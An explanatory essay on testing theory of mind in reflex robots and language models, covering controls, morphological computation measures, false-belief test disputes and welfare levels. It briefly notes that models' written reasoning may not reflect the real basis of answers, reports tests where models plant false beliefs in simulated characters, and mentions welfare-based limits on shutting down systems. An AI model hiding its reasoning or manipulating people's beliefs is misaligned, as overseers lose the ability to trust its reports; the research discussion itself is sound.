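A more precise method is to edit the robot's record. Suppose its memory has an entry for where the rival last saw the food. The experimenter changes the entry from the left box to the right one, but changes nothing the robot can sense. If the robot now acts as though the rival will go right, the entry guides its choice. The experimenter still can't tell from the edit alone whether the entry represents a belief or a fact about past lines of sight.

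### Two controllers in two bodies

Testing a reflex controller in one body and a more complicated controller in another would leave us unable to say which difference mattered. A two-by-two design runs both controllers in both bodies. Here one controller is a reflex and the other keeps a record of what the rival has seen. The bodies differ only in whether the light sensors are set wide or narrow. Each row of the table is a different possible outcome, with invented scores in per cent:

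| Outcome | Reflex, wide | Reflex, narrow | Record, wide | Record, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body effect only | 90 | 50 | 90 | 50 |
| Controller effect only | 50 | 50 | 90 | 90 |
| Interaction | 90 | 50 | 95 | 93 |

In the first outcome, changing the body lowers the score by 40 points whichever controller is used. Changing the controller makes no difference, and the record of the rival's view does not raise the score. In the second outcome, the record raises the score by 40 points in either body.

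The third outcome shows why all four scores are necessary. An experimenter with only the wide-set body would find a gap of 5 points between the controllers and might conclude that the record hardly matters. In the narrow-set body the gap is 43 points. The interaction is the difference between these gaps:

(93 − 50) − (95 − 90) = 38 points

The new body lowers the score by 40 points for the reflex and by 2 for the controller with the record, so the difference is again 38 points. Averaging over the two controllers hides this difference, because it gives a drop of 21 points, which matches neither controller.

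Scores near 100% have little room to rise, which can create an apparent interaction. Comparing odds is one way to check for this. The new body lowers the reflex robot's odds of passing from 9:1 to 1:1, a factor of 9, but lowers the other robot's odds from 19:1 to about 13:1, a factor of only 1.4. A ceiling effect therefore doesn't fully explain the interaction in this example.

The number of independent trials also matters. With 100 for each score, the 95% confidence interval for the interaction would run from about 25 to 51 points. But a robot repeating the same path 100 times does not produce 100 independent results. It is better to vary the layout between trials and, if possible, to build more than one robot of each type.

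If the controller with the record had dropped to 60% in the narrow-set body, it might have been relying on the lamp, as the reflex does, or its new sensors might have failed to detect the rival. Testing whether it could still detect the rival would help to tell these explanations apart.

### Measuring the body's contribution

Some researchers have tried to put a number on how much of a behaviour comes from outside the controller. Zahedi and Ay (2013), in *Quantifying Morphological Computation*, treat everything outside it, including the robot's own body, as the "world". Let *W* be the state of the world now, *A* the controller's action and *W*′ the next state. One of their measures rests on the conditional mutual information:

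*I*(*W*′;*W*|*A*) = *H*(*W*′|*A*) − *H*(*W*′|*W*,*A*)

*H* is uncertainty in bits; a fair coin toss has 1 bit. The first term is our uncertainty about the next state if we know only the action. The second is our uncertainty if we also know the present state. The measure is therefore how much knowing the present state reduces our uncertainty about the next one when we already know the action. Zahedi and Ay divide it by its maximum so that it runs from 0 to 1.

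Suppose a robot is always on either the left or the right side of an arena, with equal probability, and its controller tosses a coin at each step to command "left" or "right". If walls hold the robot in place, we can predict its next position exactly from its present position, but the command doesn't help. The measure is then 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the robot always goes to the commanded side, the measure is 0 − 0 = 0, because the command alone determines its next position. Zahedi and Ay get the same values for both extremes in a similar two-state model.

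Now suppose the wheels slip at random on half the steps, leaving the robot where it was. It ends up on the commanded side three-quarters of the time, because it is already there half the time and half of the remaining moves succeed. If we know only the command, we have 0.81 bits of uncertainty about where it ends up. If we also know which side it started on, we are uncertain only when it has to cross, and the average uncertainty falls to 0.5 bits. The measure is 0.81 − 0.50 = 0.31 bits.

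The measure can show differences that a score would miss. *Evaluating Morphological Computation in Muscle and DC-motor Driven Models of Human Hopping* (Ghazi-Zahedi, Haeufle and colleagues, 2015) compared three simulated hoppers, all tuned to reach a height of 1.07 metres. The measure was 7.2 bits for the hopper with realistic muscle fibres and about 5.0 bits for both the one with simplified muscle and the one with an electric motor. The three had equal values during most of the flight phase, because only gravity and momentum determined their motion. The realistic muscle contributed most on the ground, when it was most contracted, but an average over the whole hop hides these changes between phases.

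The measure can fail for reflex robots, the machines we most want to use it on. If the robot held in place by walls uses a reflex instead of a coin toss, commanding "left" on the left side and "right" on the right, its command reveals its position. Knowing the position then adds nothing, so the measure drops from 1 to 0, even though the walls hold the robot exactly as before.

Zahedi and Ay found the same problem with one of Braitenberg's light-steered vehicles. This measure gives the vehicle 0, while their alternative, which starts at 1 and subtracts what the action adds once we know the state of the world, gives it 1. They say the right answer depends on whether we count the wires between sensors and motors as part of the controller or part of the body. The measure fails completely only when each action reveals the state of the world. That wasn't true of the hoppers, which were also deterministic,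 because the same command could occur in many different states. Adding noise to the sensors helps, and Zahedi and Ay did this in an experiment with a motor-driven pendulum, but the noisy robot differs slightly from the one that took the test.

A high value can also mislead. Suppose the commands mean "stay" and "switch sides" and the robot always obeys. The next side is perfectly predictable from the command and the present side together, but not from either alone, so the measure is 1 bit, the same as for the robot stuck between walls. Ghazi-Zahedi and Rauh (2015), in *Quantifying Morphological Computation based on an Information Decomposition of the Sensorimotor Loop*, explain that the measure adds what only the world contributes to what the world and the action contribute jointly. They recommend using the first part alone, which is 0 for the obedient robot. They also note that their calculation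 starts from a correlation and does not measure causes.

In a theory-of-mind test, the measure's "world" would include the robot's body, the screens and the rival, so we could not tell from a high value which of them was responsible. Estimating the measure also takes a lot of data. Ghazi-Zahedi and colleagues divided position, speed and acceleration into 300 levels each, which allows 27 million combinations, and had 8,000 readings per hopper. They argue that a few hops are enough for a deterministic model, but a real robot with slipping wheels would need many more readings.

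The measure's main limitation here is that it doesn't test reasoning about minds. Zahedi and Ay give the example of a factory robot whose builders program it to cancel out any uncontrolled effects of its own body. Its body contributes little in their sense, but that doesn't show that the robot reasons about what its co-workers believe.

### Does removing the body remove the thing we want to study?

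Supporters of embodied cognition could object to any attempt to separate the effects of body and layout from reasoning. Casacuberta, Ayala and Vallverdú describe a view in which brain, body and environment influence one another continuously and so can't be divided into clear-cut parts. Hoffmann and Pfeifer likewise argue that the idea of cognition as pure computation is severely limited. If they are right, an experimenter who removes the contributions of body and layout may also remove some of the robot's cognition, and then wrongly conclude that the robot lacks it.

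The objection is right that when controller and body interact strongly, it makes little sense to ask what percentage of a pass belongs to each, just as nobody can say how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width. But we can still find out how the area changes when the width changes. The two-by-two design likewise tests what happens when one factor changes, without assuming that the factors' contributions simply add up. Researchers who favour the embodied view use such comparisons themselves. In the Puppy experiments, they changed the gait and the floor separately to see how each affected the robot.

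A robot that succeeds because of its body or the test layout has still succeeded. The Didabots did build heaps, even though this depended on the gap between two detectors. Likewise, the reflex robot with wide-set sensors does turn towards the food its rival cannot see. The controls count against the claim that it worked out what the rival could see, but they don't show that it is any less competent in that arena.

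If every robot in a room counts as embodied, embodiment cannot distinguish robots that understand their rivals from those that don't. Riegler (2002), in *When is a cognitive system embodied?*, warns that nobody seems able to define embodiment in a way that excludes trivial cases, such as merely being in a complex environment. This weakens any appeal to embodiment to argue that the robot, its body and the arena together have a theory of mind, even if the controller does not.

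The claim that the reflex robot's whole system, including its body, the lamp and the screen, tracks what the rival knows can also be tested. If it does, it should respond when only the rival's past has changed, wherever in the system the tracking takes place. With the body, lamp and screen all in place, the robot will still score 50% on this test from the same starting position, so the combination does not track what the rival knows either.

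## Do the same cautions apply to language models and to robots run by them?

Most of the same cautions apply to language models and to robots run by them. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict the next word. The wording of a test can lead it to the right answer, much as a well-placed screen can steer a reflex robot. The comparison is limited because we know exactly how a reflex robot works, but nobody has shown that a language model reaches its answers in a simple way.

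### What corresponds to body and layout

In a text test, the wording and the order of events correspond to the layout. Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, used a story in which Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She cannot see inside, and she reads the label. The model must complete a sentence such as "She loves eating", and the correct word is "chocolate". Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made the bag transparent, which changed the correct word to "popcorn". GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, gave "popcorn" a probability of 58%. In an earlier run, Ullman had accidentally left an extra space between two sentences, and "chocolate" was more likely, at 53%. A human reader would hardly notice the extra space, just as someone watching the imaginary robot might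 not notice that its sensors had moved by 4 cm.

The wording of a question can also affect a model's score. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave language models and people several kinds of test, including stories about social blunders. In one story, Jill has just bought new curtains, and her friend Lisa tells her they are horrible. The researchers asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The correct answer was no, as it was for every story of this kind. OpenAI's GPT-4 did badly, mostly because it answered that it could not tell from the story. When the researchers asked instead whether the speaker was more likely to have known or not known, GPT-4 got every story right.

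Meta's LLaMA2-70B beat the human participants on the original question, but follow-up tests suggested that it may simply have tended to answer that people did not know. A model with this tendency would get a perfect score if the right answer were always no, just as a robot that always drifted to the right would find the hidden food if it were always on the right.

The standard tests appear in many publications, so a language model's training data may include them. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) considers this likely for GPT-4. Strachan and colleagues wrote new stories with the same logic as the published ones, and GPT-4 did about as well on them, so it had not simply memorised the wording, though it could still have learned how such stories usually go. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) add that a company can keep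 updating its model on new test items, which makes the model look more sophisticated while its method stays the same.

For a language model, the nearest thing to a robot's body is the software around it. Hidden instructions, a setting that makes the model reason in writing before it answers, and links to other programs can all affect the result. Hu and colleagues mention a system by Tang and Belle in which the language model translates a story into logical expressions and a separate program works out who believes what. This improved the model's performance, but some of the improvement came from the separate program.

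### The dispute of 2023 and 2024

Kosinski tested ten language models on 40 false-belief stories. Half were like the popcorn story. The other half followed the Sally-Anne pattern: John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. Research assistants who did not know the hypothesis wrote the stories, so that the models could not have seen them before. Each story came in two versions, with the correct and incorrect answers swapped, and each version had three questions. A model got credit for a story only if it answered all six questions correctly. A model that guessed between the two possible words would get credit for about one story in 64.

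The first version of GPT-3, from 2020, solved about 40% of the stories, GPT-3.5 solved 90% and GPT-4 solved 95%. Kosinski suggested that an ability like theory of mind may have emerged as a by-product of improving language skills. In the version of the study published in 2024, GPT-4 scored lower, at 75%, comparable to six-year-old children, according to Hu and colleagues.

Kosinski's scoring made it very unlikely that a model would pass by guessing, but a behaviour rule could still earn full marks on the popcorn stories: "if the question is about what Sam believes, give the word on the label". Ullman's alterations make this rule fail. When the story said that Sam could not read, GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 98% as what she believed was in the bag. When Sam had filled the bag and written the false label herself, the probability was 87%. In the cat story, Ullman asked where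 Mark, who had moved the cat to the box, would think it was. GPT-3.5 gave the basket a probability of 99%.

Ullman argues that such failures should outweigh a high average. If a machine gets a hundred small multiplications right but fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers rather than learned to multiply. This argument is persuasive when the harder item needs only the same skill, but Ullman's alterations may also need other skills, such as working out what someone can see through glass. Strachan and colleagues gave alterations of this kind to GPT models and to 757 people. The models did poorly, as Ullman had found, but the people also failed on half of the alterations. Since the people presumably had a theory of mind, failing one of these stories does not by itself show that a language model lacks one.

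Kosinski also extended the cat story so that Mark moved the cat while John was watching. The probability GPT-3.5 gave to John looking in the basket, where he had put the cat himself, fell to 10%. GPT-3.5 was therefore not just naming the place where John had last put the cat, but a rule that John will look where he last saw it would give the same result.

Kosinski took the high scores to mean that either these models have theory of mind or the standard tests do not measure it. Ullman rejects both options, since we can trust the tests for children and still doubt a machine that passes them. We have more to go on than their answers, because children have had far less language to learn from than the models, and we have reason to think that the two work differently inside. Hu and colleagues give the example of an engineer who programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects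 a red dot. The robot would pass the mirror test, in which an animal or child touches a mark on its own face after seeing its reflection. Its success would show neither that it recognises itself nor that the test is useless for children.

### Do the old failures persist?

Many of these cautions do not apply. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories based on Ullman's alterations because newer models might have trained on the originals. They tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and ran Anthropic's Claude both with and without this step. Each alteration had two questions worth one point each, and a model could get half a point for coming close or correcting itself. The second column shows the probability GPT-3.5 gave to the wrong answer about the character's belief in Ullman's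 version.

| Alteration | GPT-3.5, wrong answer (2023) | Claude | Claude without reasoning | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 | Grok 3 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container with false label is transparent | 95% | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Character cannot read | 98% | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Friend tells character the truth about the contents | 97% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Character wrote the false label | 87% | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
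| Object moves between transparent containers | 94% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Object is on the containers, not in them | 97% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mover tells character about the move | 97% | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

On five of the seven alterations, Claude got all 10 points with reasoning and 7 without it. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes a model more reliable at finding answers it could already find, and they doubt that reasoning adds a new kind of theory of mind.

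No model solved the other two alterations. In one, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is out. Adu then comes back into the room, where he should be able to see the flower. In its written reasoning, Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. It seems to have followed a familiar script rather than the details of this story. De Haan and colleagues suggest instead that the models fail because they cannot picture the scene.

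The wording may also partly explain the mistake. In Ullman's version, John looked around the room, but in the new one Adu only entered it and did not know what had happened. A reader could take the question to be about what Adu thinks before he notices the flower. De Haan and colleagues did not give these stories to people, so we cannot tell how many would make the same mistake. Newer models may no longer make it.

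Some models do well on false-belief questions but badly on true-belief ones. De Haan and colleagues reproduce scores that Kim and colleagues collected in 2025 with reworded Sally-Anne stories. OpenAI's o1-preview answered 100% of the false-belief questions correctly but only 36% of the true-belief ones. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern, with 38.5% correct on false beliefs and 80.5% on true ones. An experimenter who asked only about false beliefs would have given o1-preview a perfect score and missed that it often answered wrongly when the character was not mistaken.

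In an experiment published in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers asked language models for the probability that a person would look in each place, instead of a single answer. The person leaves an object in a blue container, and it ends up in a red one without her knowledge. People who know where the object is tend to overestimate the chance that she will look there, a bias called the curse of knowledge. GPT-5 did not show this bias and gave the blue container about 100% in every condition. GPT-4o showed the reverse of the human bias, giving the blue container 43% when the object's new location was unknown and about 77% when it was known.

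GPT-5's answers were therefore more accurate than people's usually are, but less like them. Whether this counts in its favour depends on what we want to know. Hu and colleagues distinguish between whether a model gives the same answers as people and whether it computes them in the same way, and they think much of the dispute comes from confusing the two questions.

### Acting on beliefs

A model that can say what someone believes may still be unable to use that information. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* by asking six models to give characters particular beliefs. The models could only move characters and objects around a simulated building, not talk to the characters. For example, to make Olivia wrongly believe that a clock is in the cupboard, a model could put it there while she watches, send her out and then take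 it away.

The researchers also turned each task into a quiz. The model read a story in which the goal had been achieved and had to answer every question about the story correctly. The table gives the percentages, calculated from the published counts, for the 440 tasks that involved a false belief.

| Model | Achieved the goal by acting | Answered the whole quiz correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 77% |
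| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 84% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Under 1% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 7% |

Forty people attempted the same tasks on a click-and-drag screen, and their overall score fell between those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. These people had first passed two simple tasks of the same kind, so they were not a random sample.

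A quiz alone would have greatly overstated what three of the models could do. GPT-5 did about equally well in both forms, but it mostly failed different tasks. It failed 90 tasks when it had to act and 102 when it had to answer questions. It failed 28 tasks in both forms, compared with about 21 expected if the two results were unrelated. The overlap should have been much larger if GPT-5 had used a single record of each character's beliefs in both forms and errors in that record had caused most of the failures. But slips in planning or reading could also have caused many of them.

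The tasks had the same underlying goals in each of five settings, including a hospital and a wedding reception. Slater and colleagues report that the setting affected the models more than it affected people, and suggest that the models may rely more on word associations. But the evidence for this is weak on the false-belief tasks. GPT-5's scores varied by about 4 percentage points across settings, and people's by about 2. With only 88 of these tasks per setting, chance alone could produce a spread of 4 points. When the researchers pooled all the models and tasks, however, scores in two of the settings differed modestly from those in the comparison setting, a government building.

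A model could succeed with a fairly simple method, which is to record where each character last encountered an object. Butterfill and Apperly call these records registrations. They could be enough because the characters go wherever the model sends them and believe whatever they last witnessed. Goals about what one character believes another believes would require records of these records. Slater and colleagues accept that their results do not show how the models solve the tasks, and that shortcuts could explain the results.

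### Evidence from inside the models

We cannot tell from behaviour alone whether a system infers a mental state or goes straight from the observable facts to an answer. With a language model, researchers can also examine the activity of its artificial neurons. Hu and colleagues cite a study by Jamali and colleagues (2023), which gave models stories written for a study that recorded single neurons in people. The models' internal activity contained information about whether a belief in the story was true or false.

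This makes it less likely that the models simply match words, but it does not show that they use the information. To answer questions about a story, a model has to keep track of many facts about who was where and when. A researcher could train a small program to extract "Sally is mistaken" from those facts even if the model never combined them that way. Labash and colleagues' food-seeking networks raised the same problem, because their inner layers revealed whether the dominant agent saw the food.

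A stronger test is to change the model's internal activity, much as an experimenter could edit a robot's record of what its rival saw. If researchers altered a pattern that seems to represent Sally's belief about the marble, the model should change its prediction of where she will go, its explanation of her search and its choice of how to help her, but still give the marble's real location correctly. That would suggest that one internal state guides several kinds of answer, which is hard to explain with a separate rule for each question. As with the robot's record, the state might still represent only where Sally last saw the marble.

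A model's written reasoning cannot replace this kind of evidence. De Haan and colleagues point out that it does not always give the real basis for an answer. GPT-5 and Claude also return only summaries of their reasoning, and GPT-5's summaries often left most of it out.

### Do current models have some theory of mind?

The best argument that language models have theory of mind is the range of tasks they can do. GPT-4 matched or exceeded people at recognising false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, and its scores did not drop on newly written stories. Street and colleagues, cited by Hu and colleagues, found that GPT-4 outperformed people on stories with six levels of belief about belief. GPT-5 can use what characters have seen both to answer questions about them and to produce beliefs in them. No single crude rule explains all these results. De Haan and colleagues treat acting as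 if one has a skill as equivalent to having it, and by that standard the best current models have at least some theory of mind.

Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, reports that most researchers who have studied the question are sceptical. One reason is that systems can learn to perform tasks that seem to need theory of mind without using it. van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn (2025), in *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI*, describe two programs that play a negotiation game called Coloured Trails. One reasons explicitly about the other player's mind, while the other learned statistical patterns from records of people playing, and they did about equally well. Language models have learned from far more human behaviour than the second program did, much of it described in terms of what people think and want.

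This shows that a shortcut is possible, not that a language model uses one. When the imaginary robot turned towards the hidden food, we could point to the shaded sensor and work out exactly when the robot would fail. Saying that a language model is "only predicting words" doesn't give us that kind of explanation, because it fits any answer the model might produce. A useful rival explanation has to predict particular errors. The rule "she will look where she last saw it before leaving" correctly predicts that models will go wrong when the flower is in plain view. But it also predicts that they will fail when Lin phones Adu to tell him about the move, and the 2026 models passed that test. The sceptic can add a rule about phone calls, but each added rule makes the explanation more complicated and needs its own evidence.

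People use shortcuts too. Van der Meulen and colleagues note that we usually rely on habit in everyday encounters, such as opening a door for a colleague, and think about the other person's mind only when something unexpected happens. Evidence that a model uses a shortcut on one test therefore does not show that it can only use shortcuts.

One of the strictest controls for reflex robots is to change only what the rival saw earlier. This does not work on text, because a language model computes each word from the text before it, so its present input contains the past. If the rival watched the hiding in one story and was outside in another, even a simple rule about the word "outside" could distinguish the two. The experimenter has to vary how the story conveys the rival's ignorance, so that no word or phrase reliably signals it.

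On present evidence, the best models seem able to work out what people in a story believe across a wide range of cases, with some odd gaps. It is still unclear whether they do this by attributing mental states.

### When a language model controls a robot

Both the physical layout and the wording can make a test of a robot run by a language model misleading. Suppose we replace the imaginary robot's two wires with a language model, and a camera program describes the scene to it in words. If the description is "the rival cannot see the food on the right", the camera program has already worked out what the rival can see, and the model only has to choose that food. If the description gives only the positions of the rival, the screen and the food, the model has to work out the line of sight. The same robot in the same arena could pass with the first description and fail with the second. Zeng and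 colleagues' blindfold robots got similar help from image software that reported whether another robot was wearing a blindfold.

An experimenter could test for this by rewording the description without changing the arena, then moving the screen while keeping the style of the description the same. Rewording alone should not change the robot's choice. The log of past events also needs checking, because if the software records "rival absent" during the hiding, the robot could pass by following a rule about that phrase.

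Some models can take images directly, so they don't need a written description, but the camera's position and the lighting then matter again. In the container experiment from the 2026 workshop, GPT-5 gave the same pattern of answers with pictures as with text, while GPT-4o became inconsistent. That experiment used prepared pictures, whereas a robot has to find the relevant objects in its own camera view and keep track of them as it moves. The people around it also may not go where it needs them to, unlike the characters in Slater and colleagues' building.

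Chella (2026), in *Sentient AI in robots and agents*, proposes testing what the body contributes by running the same controller in a physical care robot, in a detailed simulation and through an interface with no body. Researchers would first predict in writing which abilities each of several changes should damage. They would then shift the robot's camera view, disrupt its sense of where it is or delete part of its memory. A general drop in performance would not count, because it could come from noise or overload. Chella has not carried out the study, which is mainly about self-location, memory and possible signs of feeling. To test theory of mind, researchers would have to add a task that depends on what a patient or nurse has seen. The comparison between bodies would still be useful, because the controller stays the same while the body changes.

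### Consciousness and moral status

The result of a theory-of-mind test is not evidence about whether a system feels anything. Most three-year-olds fail the Sally-Anne task, but nobody concludes that they cannot suffer. Chella separates sentience, meaning experiences that can be good or bad for the one who has them, from abilities such as pursuing goals or monitoring one's own errors, and warns against treating evidence for one as evidence for another. The same caution applies to moral status, meaning whether we can wrong a being for its own sake. If moral status depends on the capacity to suffer, a robot may have none even if it tracks what everyone in a room believes.

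More direct signs of feeling are subject to what the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call the gaming problem. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of descriptions of pain, fear and pleasure and of how people express them. They can therefore produce the signs that persuade us someone is suffering, whether or not they are suffering, and without intending to deceive anyone. When a dog limps and licks its paw, we can at least rule out that it learned this from written descriptions of pain. Published theory-of-mind tests raise a similar problem, but a researcher can write a new false-belief story. It is harder to think of a sign of feeling that people have never written about.

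If a care robot says "I am worried about you", Chella counts this as weak evidence of sentience. He would want to know whether changing one internal state changes what the robot says, remembers, plans and does, all in the predicted way. Training can also produce apparent preferences. If a company rewards a model for refusing certain requests, its refusals could look like distress. Chella therefore recommends comparing a model before and after such training, and checking whether a robot's stated preferences match its choices when choosing means giving something up.

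Chella's scheme grades each ability separately, from Level 0 for no relevant evidence to Level 4. Words or behaviour that role-play or imitation could explain reach only Level 1. Level 4 requires experiments showing that a specific internal mechanism produces the ability. Even then, he says, the experiments cannot show that any experience accompanies it. He reserves Level 5 for exceptional cases, in which strong and independently repeated evidence from several areas, including welfare, justifies special precautions. The scheme separately records how alive or caring the robot seems to people, and this cannot raise its level.

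Collecting evidence is worthwhile even though it can never settle the question, because the levels are meant to guide decisions made under uncertainty. At Level 4, Chella would have researchers avoid experiments designed mainly to cause distress and justify any that frustrate a system's preferences. At Level 5, he would add outside oversight and possibly limits on copying, altering or shutting down the system. A high score on a theory-of-mind test would not trigger any of these measures, because it is not evidence about welfare.
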